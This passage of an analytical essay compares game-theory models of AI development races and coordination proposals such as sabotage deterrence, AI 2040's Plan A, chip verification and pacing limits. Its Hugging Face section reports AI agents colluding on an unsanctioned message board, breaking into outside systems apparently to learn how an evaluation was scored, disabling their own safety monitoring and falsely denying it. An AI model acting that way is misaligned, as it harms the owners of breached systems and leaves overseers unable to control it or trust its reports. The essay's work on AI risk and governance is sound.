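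Less hostility between rivals always helps. Not knowing each other's progress also helps, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues, because a team that learns it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns its rival is close has a reason to hurry. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that players in a laboratory may behave similarly.

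The percentages help compare the two scenarios, but they are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real value of µ. If one winner will take everything, losing is nearly as bad as disaster, so e is close to 1, though there may be only two serious competitors. A slow takeoff lowers e by making second place worth something, but it also brings in more teams. The chance of disaster is 67 percent with two completely hostile teams that know their own abilities and 72 percent with five half-hostile ones, so the added risk from extra teams roughly cancels the benefit of lower stakes.

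### When it helps to know where rivals stand

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a number, m, for how decisive a lead is. A state ahead by 0.1 has a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 99 percent if m is 50.

This changes the result about information. When leads are not very decisive, public knowledge of everyone's ability makes the race safer than secrecy does, because states that find they are far apart stop competing so hard. When small leads nearly settle the matter, openness is more dangerous, because states that find they are close cut their precautions drastically. In one example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes at m = 6. (Complete ignorance, even of one's own ability, is still at least as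 safe as knowing only one's own.)

Both dangers have historical examples. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also set off a race, but between two countries that really were close. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, so the cases can't show how often either danger occurs.

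States that expect rapid progress are likely to think small leads are decisive. So letting rivals see each other's progress should help in a slow takeoff but could backfire in a rapid one. That complicates the usual advice for transparency, at least for rivals who have no agreement to hold back.

Another 2013 assumption, that only the winner can cause a disaster, makes a world with many developers look safer than it is. In a slow takeoff, a careless company in fifth place could still release a system that does terrible damage. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both states' precautions count equally, two completely hostile states that don't know their own abilities may take only half as much care as they would if only the winner's precautions counted. Each still bears the full burden of its own precautions, but those precautions now provide only half the protection against disaster.

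### Why economists disagree about fear

One might expect rivals to slow down if the possible disaster is bad enough. Recent models disagree about this.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a shared disaster has no effect on a winner-takes-all race. A country deciding whether to deploy its AI compares being first with being second. If an AI disaster would hurt it equally in both cases, the size of the disaster doesn't affect the comparison. If deployment costs 1 unit, the AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster would do 100 units of damage to each side, then by Tan's formulas rivals will race to deploy for any prize worth more than 1.1. But the winner can expect to gain overall only if the prize is worth more than 12.2, and the two sides together only if it is worth more than 23.3. If the damage to each side is 1,000 instead,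 the last two figures rise to 112 and 223, but the first stays at 1.1.

The argument assumes that if one country holds back, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), instead models two countries that choose in advance between a normal and an accelerated programme, and assumes that acceleration produces riskier AI. One country's restraint can then make disaster less likely. When the countries think the drawbacks of accelerating outweigh the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, although they may still race if each expects the other to.

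A newer RAND paper by Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is gloomier. In the simplest version of its model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds AI-designed superweapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike, and every addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

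Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, look at companies instead of countries. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety, and when there are more companies, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

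Whether extra resources help depends on the same critical number. Below it, giving each company more computing power lowers the risk, because the company spends some of it on safety, but above it, more resources raise the risk. A limit on chips could therefore make a race between two or three companies more dangerous, even while delaying AGI. The Chicago model gives more reason to hope that promises would work. If one company can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, since they have less need to hurry to keep up.

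Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that greater danger makes restraint easier, the opposite of Tan's conclusion. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, and the risk depends on how far the more advanced AI is ahead of safety research. Suppose that racing would raise both companies' profits by 20 percent a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as AI can. Slowing to the pace of safety research would reduce their profit growth by 10 percentage points. They do better by slowing down together if racing brings a risk equivalent to more than a 10 percent chance of disaster a year. At 5 percent a year they would race, since in the model they can lose only their own profits. Most other people would presumably want them to stop racing at a much lower level of risk.

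The models' results differ mostly because of their assumptions about whether one side's restraint makes disaster less likely. Restraint helps if rivals can see it and have time to respond, but not if the rival will launch next week regardless. Tan's assumptions better fit the last weeks of a rapid takeoff, when the winner may take everything, while Fudenberg and Koh's better fit a slow takeoff. In an older model, *To regulate or not* (2019), the danger falls only on the developer who ignored safety. That assumption is reasonable for a product recall, but not for an AI that escapes everyone's control.

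Rivals may also be wrong about what they stand to gain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the common view that racing is in a country's interest whatever its opponent does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If these papers are right, better information about the risks might do more good than a treaty that requires governments to act against their interests. But governments would have to believe the information, and a government that expects victory to bring world domination will be hard to convince.

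### Five conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate, with each maintaining an acceptable level of safety. The conditions are that developers trust each other to cooperate, everyone gains a lot from cooperation, a developer loses little when others cheat, cheating brings little advantage, and everyone loses a lot when everyone cheats.

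These conditions come from a simple comparison. Let p be the chance that the other developer cooperates. Cooperating is worthwhile if:

p × (both cooperate) + (1 − p) × (only I cooperate) > p × (only I cheat) + (1 − p) × (both cheat)

Suppose the four outcomes, in that order, are worth 10, 0, 8 and 4. A developer should then cooperate if p is above two-thirds. The threshold drops to one-third if either cooperating with a rival who cheats is worth 3 instead of 0, or mutual cheating is worth 1 instead of 4. But if cheating on a cooperative rival is worth 11, no value of p justifies cooperating, because cheating is worth more whatever the rival does.

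Repetition can rescue cooperation even then. The cheat gains 1 today, but if the rival retaliates, the cheat gets 4 instead of 10 in every later round. Cheating is therefore a bad idea if, after each round, there is more than about a 14 percent chance of another. Askell and colleagues point out that rapid progress would make the situation more like a game played only once. In a takeoff that lasts weeks, a developer may reasonably think that the next round will never come. (Root found that repetition made things worse, so it isn't a cure-all.)

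A slow takeoff gives developers time to build trust by keeping small promises before they make large ones. Inspectors can learn what to look for, and a false alarm needn't end an agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies, each unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop racing. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

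Quicker detection doesn't always help rivals. When a company can soon tell whether its rival has stopped, it is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. To avoid this, monitoring has to be fast enough that a company loses almost nothing by stopping first.

Trust is harder when there are more developers. Suppose one violation would ruin an agreement, and each rival is 90 percent likely to keep it. A developer with one rival can be 90 percent confident that the agreement will hold. With four rivals, that falls to 66 percent, just under the two-thirds needed in the example, and with nine it falls to 39 percent. But only rivals close enough to benefit from cheating count. A company three years behind can break its promise without worrying the leaders, at least if the agreement is about who builds the most capable AI. By that standard, at least four American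 companies counted in late 2026, and probably several Chinese ones.

A faster takeoff makes cheating more rewarding, because a few months of secret work produce a much larger lead. Fudenberg and Koh show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their best models for a while before release, because a company that cheats can get further ahead before anyone reacts. This is a practical worry, since Anthropic has kept some of its best models for its own use.

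The loss from keeping a promise to hold back while others cheat also depends on speed. In a slow takeoff, a company that kept its promise might lose a year's sales and then catch up. In a rapid takeoff that one actor will dominate, the company might lose everything. Having more developers helps a little, because a cheat who gets ahead of one rival still has to compete with the others.

The speed of AI development and the number of actors have less predictable effects on what developers share. In the earlier example from Tan's model, guaranteeing the loser about 48 percent of the prize would stop both sides from deploying too early. Such a guarantee is easier to make while nobody knows who will win, and easier to negotiate between two countries than among twenty.

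The slow scenario looks worst when judged by whether rivals would share the losses. If an AI suddenly escaped control, the developer's chief executive would be in as much danger as anyone else, and so would have good reason to be cautious. Gradual disempowerment would probably hurt workers and voters long before it hurt the owners of AI companies, who might get richer for years while other people lost their influence. A company will avoid something that harms only itself whether or not it trusts its rivals, but even complete trust will not make companies give up something that benefits them all.

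Customers, courts and regulators can change the payoffs too. Askell and colleagues suggest that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because unsafe drugs cost them so much. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, thinks something similar is happening in AI, where the pressure to release better models has encouraged developers to build better alignment tools. This argument is plausible for failures that customers notice, such as an assistant that deletes their files. It is less convincing for an AI that behaves well in every product but would seize power if it could, because customers can't tell it from a safe one until it is too late.

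### The break-in at Hugging Face

Much of the optimism about slow takeoffs depends on warning shots. A warning shot helps only if people hear about the accident, agree on what it means, and change something that makes another one less likely.

A fairly good test of this came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and the economist Kenneth Rogoff (2026) called it a "stark warning" to policymakers in Washington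 and Beijing.

In September, Amodei publicly called for slowing AI development to let safety research and institutions catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support the tools a slowdown would need. On September 29, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI* (2026), the state claims the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

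Companies also became more open about earlier accidents. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counts 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October, most from May or June. In one, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). So there were warning shots before July, but almost nobody outside the company could learn from them.

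Development doesn't seem to have slowed. When METR studied Anthropic in the months after the break-in, the company was probably still improving its models at about twice its old pace. Agents also kept misbehaving. In October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and in November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

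It is hard to tell how much of the response the break-in caused. Hassabis and Amodei had said in January, six months before the break-in, that they would prefer a pause if others joined. AI was also improving quickly, which would have worried people anyway. Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on September 14 (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026), two months after the break-in and two weeks before signing the accord. If the break-in changed his mind, it did so slowly. California's lawsuit has the clearest connection because it is about the break-in.

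Companies may also have had commercial reasons to support common rules. In the Chicago model, such rules help every company by reducing the pressure to keep up, so companies might ask for them even without an accident. Some critics suspect that established companies want rules that protect them from new competitors. Comparing developers that had a serious incident with similar ones that didn't would help show whether incidents led to this support. But Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, so there is no obvious comparison group.

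The continued racing is consistent with Tan's model, in which a warning shot matters only if it changes what the racers stand to gain or lose. A warning shot could speed them up if each side thinks its own AI is the safer one. In the earlier example, a country that thought its AI was 90 percent safe and its rival's only 85 percent safe would deploy first even if the prize were worthless, to keep the rival from doing so.

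The California lawsuit could be the kind of change Tan has in mind, because it might make one developer pay for an accident. A private penalty of 10 for unsafe deployment would raise the prize needed to start a race from 1.1 to 2.2, still far below the 23.3 at which deployment would benefit both sides together. Tan would also want companies to put up the money in advance, which has a stronger effect than a lawsuit that may take years.

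The break-in somewhat supports the assumption that people do more safety work when they have time. Outsiders learned about dozens of agents' and companies' failures, and several developers promised to accept audits. But a voluntary accord came more than two months after the break-in, a lawsuit about four months after, and the deadline for hiring auditors at least five months after. That would be a quick response in a ten-year takeoff. But if AI were progressing at ten times its old speed, developers would make progress that used to take more than four years before they had to hire the first auditor.

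## Proposals for coordination and what each assumes

Governments that expect a race to superintelligence could threaten anyone who tries to pull ahead, prepare to survive whatever happens, or agree with their rivals to slow down. Detailed proposals of each kind have appeared since 2025, and they rest on different assumptions about how fast AI will improve, how many countries or companies will be near the front, and how much rivals can find out about one another.

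### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then attack the power supply with malware, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that the great powers were already largely in this position, and that governments therefore mainly had to make the threat clear and keep it from escalating into a wider war.

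The proposal is based on the possibility of a rapid single-actor takeoff and aims to prevent one by keeping several powers in competition. It requires a rival to notice the attempt in time, which critics consider its main weakness. A nuclear power retaliates after an obvious attack, whereas a government sabotaging a rival's AI project has to act on a forecast. Suppose that a real bid for dominance has a 2 percent chance of occurring each year, that spies detect 80 percent of real bids, and that they raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the other years. About three alarms in four would then be false, and a government that acted on all of them would mostly attack harmless projects.

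A faster takeoff makes deterrence by sabotage harder, because satellite images would show nothing new if a company's software improved a thousandfold on chips it already owned. This kind of deterrence therefore works best when the takeoff is slow enough to watch and depends on a few huge data centres. A RAND study of preventive attack recommended spreading data centres out, which would make war less tempting but would also weaken the threat of sabotage.

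The threat of a preventive attack must also be believable. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, places Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme of the debate over how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette's RAND team at the other. If the RAND team is right that states would rarely risk a preventive attack, the threat of one won't deter many states.

WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German news story whose title means "mad proposal", reports that an American expert suggested military strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching superintelligence. This proposal is one-sided, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect the United States to face the same threat as China. One-sided strikes would protect an American lead and so bring a single dominant power closer.

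### Preparing to survive

In nuclear strategy, a country rides out an attack if it can absorb the first strike and still hit back. Missile submarines made the Cold War somewhat safer because neither side could hope to sink all of the other's, so neither had to fire at the first alarm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for RAND, applies this idea to AI. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve. The strategy does not try to win the AI race or restrict it.

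The United States can start on this proposal alone, without trusting anyone, which is its main advantage. But the proposal is hard to combine with deterrence by sabotage, which works only while data centres stay vulnerable.

Rideout assumes that no rival will get so far ahead that preparation stops mattering. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a rival that is 60 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare a defence could survive a 6-day attack only by slowing it to at least 63 days, more than ten times as long. Hardened power grids and spare communication networks might slow some attacks that much, but probably not attacks with weapons that nobody has thought of yet. Rideout is much better suited to a slow takeoff with several powers, but even then it mainly protects a country from its enemies and gives developers no extra time to find out whether their own AI is safe.

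### Promising not to abuse a lead

A country might also keep its lead and try to convince others that it won't use that lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this "restraint" and recommend that the United States at least consider it. They stress that the point is to protect Americans from a preventive war, not to do China a favour. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes gave up options for winning a nuclear war because a stable standoff was safer.

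A promise of this kind faces two special difficulties. First, AI could make the United States so powerful that any penalty for breaking its word would seem trivial, so an aggressive government would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage and then break it. Second, a Chinese leader who trusts the current American president still doesn't know how the next one will act, or how overwhelming power would change either of them.

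The usual remedy is to give whoever makes the promise something to lose by breaking it, for example by having them make it in public. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. They also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy its rivals even if it later wanted to. Some of these depend on technology that doesn't exist. A more modest measure would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that developers train AI to follow.

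Promises of restraint are more likely to prevent an attack when the adversary is unsure of the danger. Suppose China would attack if it saw more than a 10 percent chance of being destroyed. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get one if it is possible, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then use it. The combined chance is 15 percent. If American promises cut the last figure to 30 percent, the combined chance falls to 7.5 percent and China does not attack. But if China is already certain that the advantage is possible and that the United States will get it, the same promises lower the chance only from 60 percent to 30, which is still above the threshold. Restraint may therefore work for years while superintelligence is speculative, then fail soon after it becomes real.

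This proposal accepts a single dominant actor and tries to make it tolerable to foreigners. A promise by the US government can't bind a misaligned AI, and it doesn't protect Americans from a coup at home. It might not cover the companies that build the AI, though foreign governments may not see much difference between those companies and the US government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's success as a sign of American state power.

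### AI 2040

The most ambitious plan to change the course of AI development comes from people who expect a very fast takeoff. In 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes what the group thinks should happen instead. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and accept what the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The group recommends this plan and contrasts it with four other possible US responses, including a complete shutdown.

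In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles. Countries should buy time by refusing to have an intelligence explosion. Companies should publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, but keep customers' conversations private. AI should spread widely, so that no company or president has the only army of geniuses. The progress should be reversible if the deal collapses.

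The second principle does much of the work of the third, because a leader that keeps nothing secret soon has rivals right behind it.

The scenario's main dates are these:

| Date | What happens under Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal |
| 2030 | AI would have taken over all AI research without the deal |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate |
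| 2033 | Americans begin to receive a "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a year each |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at about the level of the best human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs |
| 2040 | Superintelligence arrives, once people trust the AI that will build it |

This is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. The economy grows by about 85 percent a year in 2032 and 2033, and countries later limit their growth to one doubling a year.

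The plan assumes that the deal will weaken over time, so it doesn't go more slowly. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains why in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Arms-control treaties often fail, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that has hidden some chips could, after a decade or more, use them to reach an intelligence explosion in secret. Better software also keeps reducing the number of chips a dangerous system needs. If that number halves every year, a system that takes 100,000 chips in 2030 will take about 100 in 2040, and inspectors can't search every building that could hold a hundred chips.

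The group proposes destroying computers to address a danger the deal itself creates. If computing power doubles every year from 2029, there will be 128 times as much by 2036, and a race that restarted then would be far faster than the one the deal had stopped. Each side therefore places its newest data centres where the other can reach them, and if the deal ends, all computers built since it began are destroyed.

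That threat may be hard to carry out by the time it matters. On the same assumption, destroying everything built after 2029 would leave less than 1 percent of the world's computers in 2036. By then, nine in ten Americans would no longer have jobs and would live on a dividend that rises and falls with computing power. The prospect of that loss would give both governments a strong reason to keep the deal, but also a strong reason not to destroy anything if the other side cheated a little.

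Kokotajlo's group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does. The group has also guessed that the deal has a roughly even chance of dissolving or badly weakening before 2040. If the catastrophe and breakdown estimates are both right, most breakdowns must be survivable, which depends heavily on governments' willingness to blow up data centres.

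Some critics doubt that anyone could hold AI at expert level for years, because millions of systems as good as the best human researchers might well invent something better despite the rules. The group replies that monitors would watch all research on legal computers, and that an illegal project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal. It estimates a roughly 10 percent chance that such a project would secretly reach expert-level AI by 2040. That estimate comes from a model of future research and could easily be wrong, but critics would need to explain where the unauthorized work would take place.

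### Checking for cheats

An agreement between countries that don't trust each other depends on inspection. AI 2040 relies on the fact that only a few companies design advanced chips and only a few factories make them. The two governments would allow sales only to licensed customers, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them to data centres that the other side could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way. If they found only 90 percent, the hidden stock would be nearly seven times as large, and a secret project might need much less than a decade.

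Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, which they can't yet easily tell. Monitoring devices would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre, or $50 million to $500 million for one that costs $50 billion, so money is not the main obstacle. Alexander thinks the technology would take one or two years to get ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could be turned back on once better tools were available.

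Such tools would make a treaty much easier, and governments could develop them before deciding whether they want one. IFP, an American think tank, recommends prize competitions, public test sites and a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends extending the American lead in AI to gain time, so people can support this research without accepting anything like Plan A.

Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, in Astral Codex Ten, rejects opponents' claim that chip tracking is an "Orwellian dystopia". Their objection seems weak as long as dangerous AI needs huge facilities, since rules for a few factories and data centres need not affect anyone's laptop. It will become stronger if better software makes small clusters dangerous.

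Even with good measurements, people have to make difficult decisions. If a data centre uses 3 percent more power than its declared work requires, somebody has to judge whether the cause is a bookkeeping error or a secret training run. A wrong accusation could end the deal, and so could repeatedly giving the other side the benefit of the doubt. A slow takeoff allows time for a second inspection, but in a rapid one, the cheat might gain a lead that would once have taken months to build before inspectors could arrange a visit.

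A complete shutdown would be easier to inspect, because any large group of running chips would be a violation. But it would also increase the advantage of hiding chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little while legal companies run many millions, though it might gain a great deal if everyone else had switched theirs off.

### Companies that offer to slow down

The leaders of the two most advanced American companies have proposed something less drastic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behave as badly as those but are more capable could take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

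Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He now thinks there is plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The essay suggests three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic has committed to doing unilaterally. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

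In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed putting this into law. The law would include risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the most capable models. Amodei still rejects a complete pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on chips.

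Those aims conflict unless China also slows down. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. If American companies went at half speed while China kept its current pace, China would catch up after 14 months. American AI would have made seven months of progress in that time, so the slowdown would have gained seven months. A complete American pause would use up the lead in seven months and gain the same amount of time. However much American companies slow down, they gain only seven months before China catches up, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

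If half of China's progress comes from copying American work, an American slowdown slows China too, which increases the time the same lead provides to 14 months. Kokotajlo, who believes Chinese progress mostly follows American progress, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This makes the share of Chinese progress that comes from copying one of the more important unknowns in the debate. Tighter chip controls could also lengthen the lead, but they make it harder to persuade China that the goal is safety.

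OpenAI's version focuses on how capable AI should be allowed to become. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits, with perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's and put safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

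Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text before developers give it any further training. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely fragments. Developers usually quote its logarithm, the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports OpenAI's loss figures, measured on private code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. That is a drop in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1, so a limit would have to be very exact. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would stop at a first limit until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific goal.

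Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's figures and two objections. First, each company tests its models on its own code, so one company's 0.76 may not be equivalent to another's. Second, a limit on this first stage of training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful results. He warned that this "may be a more dangerous path".

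The second objection is more serious, because a speed limit that misses much of what drives progress is harder to fix than differences in test code, which companies could fairly easily standardize. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. If that index is on roughly the same scale as Epoch AI's, where the best score rises by about 14 points a year, loss misses more than a year of progress.

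### Who sets the pace

Companies have a conflict of interest when they choose their own limits. Each would report its own score, and the leading company has the most to gain from a rule that keeps everyone in their current position. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its best models in September "at a real competitive cost", but the Rupture Brief points out that their essay names no outside verifier or government overseer. The public also has no say in a deal between a few executives, though it would bear most of the risk.

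The companies know far more than any regulator about what their systems can do, so a government that ignored them would probably set bad limits. That is a reason to consult them, but not to let them decide. Kaplan and Amodei both want outside evaluators. That would help, but METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much a company can still withhold. It is also hard to get even willing companies to agree. Altman described to OpenAI's employees three ideas for pacing that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it was to persuade every leading developer to join.

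The US government has so far left most decisions to the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary accord Trump and six companies signed on September 29 covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

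The accord had no dates until December 3, when the signatories met the president's AI task force. By December 31, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must each form an internal team to monitor the safety of their models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that company board reviews are due that month too. A company that misses a date faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

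None of these terms limits how fast AI improves. The accord therefore assumes a takeoff slow enough for auditors to find a problem, report it to a board and wait for the board to act. It could still be a first step toward a stronger pacing agreement, which would need auditors already familiar with the companies.

It also covers only American companies. Before Trump and Xi met in September, Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), they agreed to a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and to a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which would be valuable in a crisis under either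 the rapid or the slow scenario. But it doesn't commit either country to slow down.

A deal on the pace of AI development has to offer China something. Kokotajlo's group thinks China would accept an enforced tie because it is losing the race and shares many American fears. Critics reply that China won't sign a deal that keeps it behind and the United States won't sign one that lets it catch up. Plan A would let Chinese companies catch up, but Amodei's essays oppose that. Kokotajlo points out that the United States and the Soviet Union planned a war together in the 1940s while Soviet spies were stealing the secrets of the atomic bomb. However, those countries had a common enemy that was already attacking, whereas many politicians still don't believe in superintelligence.

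### Whether a slower path exchanges one danger for another

Plan A is meant to turn a rapid single-actor takeoff into a slow multi-actor one. Deterrence by sabotage has a similar goal but relies on force to stop any one state from finishing first. Amodei's pacing would slow the takeoff but keep the United States and its allies ahead, which might leave one bloc dominant.

Slowing down clearly helps with sudden loss of control. In the earlier example, developers needed six weeks to find and repair a fault in a model. They had time for one repair in a rapid takeoff, but would have time for more than 80 in ten years. Kokotajlo cautions that some faults may stay hidden until it is too late, because a capable AI could conceal them, so the number of repairs overstates the benefit. But people would also have time to invent better ways of finding faults.

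The plan would recreate some of the conditions for gradual disempowerment. With 8 percent of Americans in work, the other 92 percent couldn't strike, and the government would pay its citizens instead of taxing their wages. Voters and politicians would rely on AI forecasters to predict which policies would work. Around 2040, people would give AI the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons, to prevent coups and wars. Alexander stresses that human governments would still make policy, but by then hardly anyone would have had any economic power over them for several years.

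Plan A includes a way to limit competition, which the usual slow scenario lacks. Governments that can jointly limit computing power and growth could also agree to protect human jobs or votes without being outcompeted. In Alexander's example of why the limits matter, the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and the Chinese by 100 percent, and the United States gains ninefold on China in ten years. The system for preventing that could serve other purposes, but only if citizens make their governments use it while they still can.

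The value of a slower path depends on how much useful work people do in the extra time. In the earlier example, moving one percentage point of probability from the rapid case to the slow one was worth 0.023, because the slow case received ten times as much useful work. If so few people notice gradual disempowerment that the slow case receives 31 units of work instead of 100, the same move is worth only about 0.011. At 10 units, the amount the rapid case receives, the move is worth nothing unless the slow case is safer for some other reason.

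Slowing down by agreement could also concentrate power. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, but the US and Chinese governments would control the world's supply of advanced chips, and other countries would be little more than observers. Bostrom's singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, can arise by treaty as well as by conquest. If the two governments came to share more interests with each other than with their own citizens, people elsewhere would have few means of resisting them.

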